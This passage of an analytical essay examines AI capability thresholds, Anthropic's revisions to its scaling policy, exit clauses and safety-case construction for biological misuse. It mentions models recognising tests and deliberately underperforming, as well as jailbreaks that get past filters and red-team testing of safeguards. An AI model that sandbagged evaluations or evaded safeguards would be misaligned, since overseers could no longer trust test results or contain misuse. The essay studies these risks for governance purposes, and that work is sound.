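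But under the old rules, Anthropic could identify its own failures. Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation such as step-by-step reasoning, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that none of this had made its models less safe, which is plausible. Still, a missed deadline is easy to identify, and an outsider has no comparable way to check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

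In 2023, Anthropic set a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Reaching it would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. In 2024, it decided that the abilities it had specified didn't call for those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. A drafter who expects to learn this much in a year could label such a threshold provisional from the start.

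Elicitation becomes harder still when a model can recognise a test, because it may then hold back, and more prompting won't necessarily help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A low score therefore doesn't rule out an ability, although a high score on a sound test does establish it. A rule can account for this by applying the duty unless the developer can rule out the ability, so that an ambiguous result leads to more safeguards.

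### The moving threshold for automated research

A threshold on how much AI speeds up AI research is meant to address the danger that models improve themselves so quickly that people can't assess or control what follows. There is no test for this that can be marked like a virology exercise, and Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its own threshold.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this into two, one for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. In February 2026 it still judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell short of the first threshold, but wrote that ruling out that level of capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

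Two weeks later Anthropic replaced both. Under the version of 24 February, it would treat the threshold as met once a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace seen from 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and the difference is large. In Anthropic's illustration, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would make effective compute grow 81-fold in a year. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic improvement in one.

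The researchers would have to speed up more than that, because they also need computing power to run experiments. Using a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that labour must speed up by about the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which is nine times in this example. An AI model that doubled researchers' productivity would have met the February threshold on one reading and fallen far short on the other.

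In April Anthropic chose the more demanding reading. The threshold would now be met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the company observed or expected progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation also had to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling.

In July Anthropic raised the threshold again. Progress now had to be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen before AI made much difference. The trend also had to seem "likely" to accelerate further, whereas in April it was enough that it "could". If progress would have slowed by half without AI, and AI kept it at its old speed, this could count as a doubling under the April version but not the July one. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement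 rather than steady progress, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A borderline case soon arose under the July definition. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

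METR's broader estimate was that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A threshold of two falls in the middle of that range, so the estimate can't show which side of it Anthropic is on. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and hadn't seen the private data, interpreted the same findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

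On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows this with good reason, because a trend in test scores becomes visible only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders have little chance of checking a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

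A company can have legitimate reasons to rewrite a threshold. Anthropic's February wording was ambiguous, its April wording covered a situation it hadn't meant to include, and it eventually declared the threshold met. But outsiders would have seen much the same sequence if a company had been rewriting the threshold to stay below it. Measurement is also unlikely to get easier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to this threshold are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

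### Estimated risk

Compute and capability are proxies for what people care about, which is the chance that something terrible happens. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed stating that chance directly. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a specified harm. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a system may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Buhl and colleagues' one-in-ten-million limit has the same form.

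A risk threshold is attractive because it takes everything relevant into account, so a capable model behind strong filters might pass while a weaker one that anyone can download might fail. Setting one also forces someone to state openly how much danger is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues add that if an explicit limit is later weakened, critics can see this by comparing the new number with the old one.

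The difficulty is producing the estimate. Suppose an analyst multiplies four figures: how many people attempt an attack each year, what share of them would use this model, how much it raises their chance of success, and how often a success would kill 1,000 people. Each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If they all go in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. Even with an error of only 100, a best estimate of one in ten million could mean a true risk anywhere from one in a billion to one in 100,000. If the limit is one in a million, the developer, who usually makes the estimate, could defend a pass and a critic could defend a failure, both using reasonable assumptions.

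Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recognize this problem and don't want risk estimates to trigger decisions on their own. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the latter. They also think that regulators, not companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. This approach seems right for now. Even when a risk estimate is too rough for deciding whether to release a model, analysts can use it to spot a badly misplaced capability threshold, and they can debate the estimate before any particular product is at stake.

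### Specified safeguards

A threshold can also set how much protection is enough. The simplest version is a list of measures, such as encrypting the weights, requiring two people to approve access, and filtering every request. An inspector can check for each measure, but a company can adopt them all and still have a filter that attackers can quickly bypass. Anthropic moved away from such lists in 2024 and, in its current policy, calls them "overly rigid" for future levels of capability. It prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should cover.

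A third option, between a list and an argument, is to specify performance. For instance, Anthropic plans to develop its internal red-teaming until it finds more ways past the safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes, who earn rewards for reporting them. This leaves the method open but still gives a result to compare. Such a rule has to specify the attackers' skill, time and access, because a weak filter can look strong if the attackers give up after an hour.

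The choice of which attackers a security standard covers can affect it more than the list of controls does. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard for more dangerous models no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, or any insiders under a state's control. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company argued that the main threats at that level didn't depend on a few employees stealing the weights. An auditor who checked the controls against the amended standard would have had no reason to report a lack of protection against those insiders.

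### The case for fixed lines

The alternatives to a fixed numerical threshold leave a judgement to someone with an interest in the answer, which is the weakness that let MCAS be approved. A fixed threshold takes little work to check, which matters to a regulator with a few dozen staff. It also treats a favoured national company and a foreign newcomer alike. And a developer whose model scores 0.87 against a limit of 0.80 can't claim to have passed, even if it thinks the test is a bad one.

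The last advantage is greatest when a launch is due and a delay would be expensive. A company that has to decide whether its model is "sufficiently far" from danger will have many intelligent employees who can argue that it is. In Anthropic's current policy, even the duty to get outside review depends on this kind of judgement. A full external review becomes mandatory when the company concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and that its public report leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic has invited outside reviewers when it wasn't required to, and the trust that helps oversee the company can demand a review at any time. But under a rule like this, a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could start by concluding that its model hadn't crossed the threshold.

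A developer can evade a fixed threshold by stopping training just short of 10²⁶ operations, much as factories disappeared from the Toxics Release Inventory when they dropped below the reporting limit. It can also train a model to do well or badly on a known test. A regulator can make evasion harder by keeping some test questions secret and by retaining the power to apply the requirement to a model that falls below the threshold but has worrying abilities.

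Thresholds go out of date, so they need a rule for how they can be changed. A compute threshold can expire after a set period, perhaps a year, so that keeping it requires a new decision. For capability tests, the drafter can let experts replace the test while keeping the harm and the required action fixed. The developer shouldn't control the replacement, and a new definition shouldn't apply to a model already under assessment. If a change can't wait until the assessment ends, the developer can report the result under both the old and new wording. If Anthropic had done this in July 2026, readers could have seen whether that month's models crossed the April threshold but not the one that replaced it.

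## Keeping to a threshold once a model reaches it

A company can define a threshold precisely, measure honestly whether a model has reached it, and still decide that the promised response is too burdensome. An if-then commitment is meant to prevent this by fixing the response in advance, before a particular launch depends on it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund at the research centre GovAI, Anthropic published the first set of these commitments in September 2023 and other developers followed. Most of the evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from Anthropic, which has written at length about its own difficulties with them.

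Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. More capable models would need ASL-3 safeguards, and the models after those would need ASL-4, which the company left largely undefined until it knew more. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could protect them (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

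### What the promises were for

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea with METR in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives three original aims for the promises. They would push developers to build safeguards, because a company would be embarrassed to be caught without a safeguard it had called necessary. They would also let companies try out practices that laws could later require, and spread knowledge of the risks by linking test results to particular dangers.

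A promise can serve all three aims even if it can be broken, and Karnofsky writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. Anthropic also expected that one company could not provide some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, on its own. It hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help, so its plan for the hardest thresholds always depended on others.

### The exits

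METR's 2023 proposal included sample wording for an exit clause, in case cautious developers slowed down while reckless ones rushed ahead. Anthropic's policy had an exit clause from the beginning, and Anthropic widened it in 2024, as Williams and Freund describe in a footnote. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had exit clauses.

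| Document | What opens the exit | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's model wording, 2023 | Other developers' progress poses unacceptable risk, and the developer has exhausted other ways to prevent it | Tell staff, board and authorities that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as it can |
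| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, announce the change, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |
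| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | No set steps |

OpenAI's exit clause is the only one that sets a minimum level of safeguards, but that minimum is low if the rival has almost none. Google DeepMind's is the broadest, because the company's adoption of its own protocols depends on what the rest of the field does. In every case, the developer judges whether its own exit clause applies.

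If a developer may abandon its promise once any single rival passes a threshold first without adequate safeguards, it is likely to be free to do so eventually. Suppose it has five rivals, each with an independent 20% chance of passing the threshold first without those safeguards. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten rivals it is 89%. The promise therefore weakens as more companies reach the frontier, even if each company's behaviour stays the same.

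### May 2025: a promise that held

Karnofsky explains that Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of the model helping a novice build a weapon was low. It had not found that the model was dangerous. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. According to Anthropic, these trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in.

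The company treated doubt as a reason to act, which is the purpose of an if-then commitment. The promise also seems to have changed how the company worked. Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Other teams had to build the classifiers into the product, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to run the classifiers too. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like its policy, though he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

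Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that someone could still jailbreak any model with roughly ten hours of work, which is not much for anyone serious about building a biological weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours on the question and might be wrong. Even if he is right and the safeguard would not stop a determined attacker, the commitment still led the company to build it, as Karnofsky describes.

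The results on security were less clear. Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how much data can leave its network, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. But its staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought the weights had to be safe even from skilled employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't require protection from such employees, and he thinks Anthropic probably met this easier version even without the limits on data. Anthropic settled the question in favour of the easier version when it amended the footnote in May 2025. Karnofsky also worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from duller security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

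### February 2026: the implied pause goes

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. It kept its ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain or improve them, but it dropped language implying it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. The new policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans include regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

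The recommendations call on a developer to make a "strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe. This amounts to asking for a safety case, and it replaces lists of future safeguards. For models that could help a novice build a known type of weapon, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the product or steal the weights. For models that can automate research, it should also argue that malicious insiders, including its chief executive, could not use them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models don't have dangerous goals. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

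Anthropic commits to this standard in only two cases, both involving models past the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument and delay development as needed until it has that argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make strong arguments, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is in a close race with rivals whose safeguards it can't see.

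Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did without them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, because it would still have been bound by its promise under the old policy but is free to continue under the new one. Karnofsky says that a developer will often be in that position, because it is very hard to learn how well other companies protect their models or how capable their internal models are.

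### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky's central argument is about developers that cannot show a model is safe but cannot show it is dangerous either. METR, in its sample wording, assumed that a developer would at some point recognise an immediate danger and say so, and that governments would respond. Anthropic has been in this position on biology since May 2025, and Karnofsky expects developers to stay in it for a long time. He thinks a company that paused on such inconclusive evidence would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

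Karnofsky also says that under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to make a damaging pause or slowdown with little visible public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result.

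The next safeguards were also out of reach. ASL-4 and above were generally understood to require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. The research organisation RAND has judged its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable of these attackers, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to get such protection within two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Staff had to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary improvements, and the urgency that had produced the ASL-3 classifiers disappeared. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

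His last reason is that rivals would not stop. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Karnofsky says some companies close behind the frontier would even treat a pause as an opportunity.

He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His admission about pressure is stronger evidence for that reason, because it reflects badly on the company. It also fits Boeing's choice of a milder hazard rating for MCAS. But the pressure doesn't by itself justify the remedy, because when a heavy consequence distorts a judgement, one can either lighten the consequence or let someone else make the judgement. Anthropic mostly did the first. It has moved towards outside review, but it still decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

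### The argument about trust

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change rather than wait and break the policy quietly, but he objects that people had relied on the promise. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In an earlier online discussion, a critic objected that the policy didn't say when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that the company would never move them.

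The written policy allowed for revision and included a way out of its commitments. But Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that much of the original text and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more rigid than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression. The critics therefore have a good case that the company benefited from seeming to promise more than it had. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and promote voluntary measures at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation.

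Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. He agrees with the company's decision to abandon it, but still wants people to hold it accountable for breaking its promises. These views are consistent, because the only thing that enforces a voluntary promise is people's anger when it is broken. People who want future promises to mean something therefore have reason to be angry even if they agree with the decision. Karnofsky would prefer readers to judge each revision on its merits, with no presumption against loosening a commitment. If everyone did that, a company could get out of any commitment whenever it could argue persuasively for dropping it.

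Mowshowitz also doubts that public goals will create as much pressure as the threat of having to stop. Karnofsky thinks the old policy got most of its force from employees knowing that leadership had publicly backed a goal. He expects that missing a goal would still embarrass leaders and count against staff in performance reviews. The work on classifiers fits his explanation, but it took place while the threat was still in the policy, so it can't show whether the goal or the threat mattered. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a threshold that can halt development, danger may grow gradually and never set off an alarm, an effect he compared to boiling a frog.

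Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite negatively at first but became more positive. They describe three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and used the exit when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own model added little to the risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was the best option. They were less troubled than others partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

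They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They also list promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain capability level. Neither would have made it fall behind. Even if Anthropic was right to drop a promise it could not keep, it could have replaced more of what it removed with firm promises that it could keep.

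### November 2026: a delay outside the rules

Within nine months, Anthropic declared that it had reached the automated research threshold that had worried Karnofsky. As he understood the old policy, Anthropic would then have needed protection against state-backed attackers, and so would have had to either pause or use the exit. The new policy required the company to pursue its published plans, and to undergo an outside review if it heavily redacted its next risk report. Anthropic avoided having to break the old rule in November because it had changed it in February. As a result, nobody has seen what a developer does when it reaches a threshold with a very expensive promise attached. The one promise that Anthropic kept, on ASL-3, had what the company calls "reasonable costs".

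On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted it. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

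The delay gives Karnofsky's side some support, since a company made a sacrifice that no binding rule required. It also complicates his claim that rivals make slowing down alone a bad idea. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic gave up a sizeable part of any lead without a promise from anyone else. His remark also suggests that the clause about having a clear lead will seldom apply.

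Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which delaying the training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. In the AI Futures Project's model, if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the same model,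 so it is not independent confirmation. Both analyses assume that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Days of delay are a poor measure of the six-week pause, though, because Amodei's stated purpose was to have better protection in place before training. The pause could achieve this even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company will judge that progress itself, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the pause worked. With an if-then commitment, they could at least have compared the company's decision with a condition written down beforehand.

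In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The six-week delay is a weak test of whether it would. In December, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still called the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". Amodei doesn't present the delay as the start of a longer halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

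### Would a legal threshold fail in the same way?

The argument about rivals applies only to a company acting alone. A law covering every developer in a country removes most of it, though foreign competitors remain. Lifland sees that as a serious gap because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

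Requiring safeguards that a company can't provide also has a different effect when the requirement is a law. A company that sets itself such a requirement is promising to harm itself, whereas a legislature that sets one is imposing a ban until someone finds a way to comply, which may be what it wants. The owner of the North Sea drilling rig who couldn't show that the risks were tolerable stopped offering the rig in Britain, and nobody took this as proof that the requirement was badly designed. A government can also supply the help from security agencies that RAND thinks the strongest protection needs. But it may back down and grant exceptions, as the American offshore regulator did for BP.

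The evidence may show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous, and a law would not change that. Anthropic had no difficulty acting in that situation in May 2025, because its policy specified what to do when it was unsure. But it couldn't use such ambiguous results to persuade other companies and governments. If a law already put the burden of proof on the developer, nobody would need to be persuaded again each time a model reached the threshold. Legislators would have to be persuaded earlier, when deciding whether to pass the law, and Karnofsky's experience suggests that test results alone won't persuade them.

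Of these reasons, only the pressure to declare that a model falls short of the threshold applies fully to compulsory thresholds as well. A legal penalty could increase that pressure, since a company would risk more by admitting that its model had reached the threshold. This is an argument against letting developers judge their own models under either kind of threshold. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about the whole debate. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

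Anthropic's leaders now say something close to this. Amodei wants governments to be able to block releases, and even internal training, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports this, though he expects many contested judgement calls, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. Karnofsky thinks society can't leave the matter to the companies. He would offer a willing government a regime like the US system for approving new drugs. It would let developers choose their methods, rather than follow a fixed list of safeguards, and require them to make the case that the risk is low.

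## Building a safety case

To make the kind of case Karnofsky wants from developers, an author first specifies the system, its setting and the harm in question, then states a top claim and the acceptable level of risk. The author splits that claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to them, and looks for defeaters, which are reasons that would break a step in the argument if true. The finished case also needs a statement of confidence and a list of events that would reopen it. The steps rarely happen in order, because an author who can't find evidence for a claim has to rewrite the claim or ask the engineers to change the system.

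Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to the public through an online service, and the worry is that the model might help novices make a biological weapon.

### The system, the setting and the top claim

The description of the system has to cover more than the model. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes every model the developer plans to run, the software around them and the people who review flagged conversations. It examines each part separately before looking at how the parts could cause harm together. For example, a user might get two harmless-looking halves of a dangerous answer from two different models. Buhl and colleagues add that the author should list which later changes the case covers, such as further training or wider access, and which would require a new case.

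A safety case also needs to define the harm precisely. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. Definitions like these make the harm testable, but they exclude some people who could cause it. A trained biologist who intended harm would not count as a novice, so the developer would need a separate argument about such people.

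The top claim might then read: "The model, offered through our online service with the listed filters, will add no more than *T* expected deaths from biological attacks by novices over the next twelve months." *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes direct claims of safety from claims that safety holds only under stated constraints. This claim is of the second kind, so it would no longer apply if the developer published the weights.

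Researchers disagree about whether to choose a number for *T*. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues use one. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) prefer the phrase "unacceptable cyber risk" in their template for cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They think a number would suggest a rigour that current methods don't have, but accept that their wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Their wording is the more honest choice for now, since estimates of catastrophic risk can easily be wrong by a factor of 100. But a decision-maker who accepts it should still ask for a rough range, because otherwise two people can approve the same case while imagining very different risks.

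Buhl and colleagues describe a compromise used in other industries, which set two limits on risk. The risk must never exceed the upper limit, and if it is below the lower one, the operator need do nothing more. Between them, the operator must take every reasonable measure to reduce the risk.

### Splitting the claim and attaching evidence

Nobody can test the top claim directly, so the author breaks it down until each piece is specific enough to check. Goemans and colleagues mostly do this in two ways. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together cover it, such as one claim for each route to a weapon. Substitution replaces something untestable with something similar that can be tested, such as a practice task in place of a real attack. Both need a side-claim to justify them, such as that the list of routes is complete or that the practice task resembles the real attack.

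Authors usually draw the result as a diagram in one of two notations. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) uses the three kinds of element in its name. Goal structuring notation (GSN) uses six: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications. Here is a small piece of the biological example in each notation.

| Written out | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot help a novice plan how to acquire a dangerous virus | Claim | Goal |
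| If it doesn't help novices with a practice plan, it won't help them with a real one | Argument (substitution) | Strategy |
| The practice task is no harder than the real one, and participants tried as hard as an attacker would | Side-claim | Assumption, or justification if the author gives reasons |
| Novices plan no better with the model than with internet search alone | Sub-claim | Sub-goal |
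| Report of a controlled trial | Evidence | Solution |
| "Novice" means someone with a science degree but no biology training | Wording of the claim | Context |

GSN gives context and assumptions their own symbols, so a reviewer can find them quickly. CAE has fewer symbols to learn, and Goemans and colleagues chose it for readers who have never seen either notation. Neither notation improves the reasoning. The argument in the example depends mostly on the side-claim, which a careless author could leave unsupported in either notation. Goemans and colleagues openly leave some of their own side-claims unsupported, including the claim that they have identified every main way in which testers could underestimate a model.

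To find defeaters, the author looks for reasons each row could be wrong. For example, the developer may have picked a practice task that the model was likely to fail. Goemans and colleagues list this danger because companies want to release their products. Participants in a trial may also be less determined than someone planning an attack. The author can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system or the test, or record the doubt as a residual risk.

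*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) says that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and recommends bringing in outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws. Since nobody can pursue every doubt at once, the paper proposes ranking these doubts, called defeaters, by how likely each is to hold up, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

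### Arguing that the model cannot help enough

An inability argument is a case that the model is too weak to cause the harm, even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues start from the easiest ways to do serious damage. If a model can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with anything harder. A biological version would need experts to identify the easiest way for a novice to make a weapon, and the argument would fail if they overlooked an easier one.

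The author then chooses practice tasks and a passing score. Goemans and colleagues set the score by comparing people with different skill levels. In their cyber example, the model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. A biological version could compare undergraduates who use the model with graduate students who don't. Such trials are slow and expensive. They also don't cover people who build an automated agent around the model instead of chatting with it, so the author also needs tests in which the model works alone.

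The author must also show that testers drew out the model's full ability and that users won't find ways to increase it later. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues concede that a developer's red team is unlikely to discover the best software tools to build around a model. They suggest arguing that future tools will add only a little to the model's ability, or watching for better tools and reassessing when they appear.

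Goemans and colleagues also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of it. Models now recognise tests more often, so anyone writing a safety case today would have to justify that assumption. Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model directly on examples of the task, which should reveal a hidden ability, but they acknowledge that poor examples could leave it hidden.

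An inability argument doesn't depend on filters, so it still holds if a thief copies the weights or the company publishes them. But it stops holding as models improve. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company could still make this argument for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer make it for Opus 4, but said it might return to its earlier protections if further evaluation showed that they were enough.

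### Arguing that safeguards will stop it

A developer that can't argue that its model is unable to help cause harm can argue instead that filters and monitoring will stop it from doing so. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call this a control argument. They also describe trustworthiness arguments, which claim that a capable model reliably behaves as intended, and deference arguments, which rely on credible AI advisers vouching for the system.

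Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues work through a safeguards argument for a hypothetical assistant. Its three main claims are that the assistant can cause serious harm only by helping novices along one specified route, that the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep that risk below *T*, and that the developer will keep the safeguards in place. To support the second claim, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long it takes. Team members hold no shares in the company, so they don't gain from a good result. The developer measures account bans separately, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would spend little time looking for weaknesses in the filters.

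The next step turns hours into risk. If novices make *a* attempts a year and each success causes damage *D*, the yearly risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. Safeguards change *p*. A novice who needs *r* answers and can use *Q* answers a day would need *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model. With safeguards, the same chance of success takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting past them. The model's contribution is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model at all.

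Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 novices attempt an attack each year. With an unprotected model, 40 of them keep going for ten weeks, and each of those has a 2% chance of success, which gives 0.8 successful attacks a year. The filters add six weeks, and only 15 people persist for all sixteen, so the figure falls to 0.3. If 0.2 attacks a year would have succeeded without any model, the safeguarded model adds 0.1 and the unprotected one would have added 0.6.

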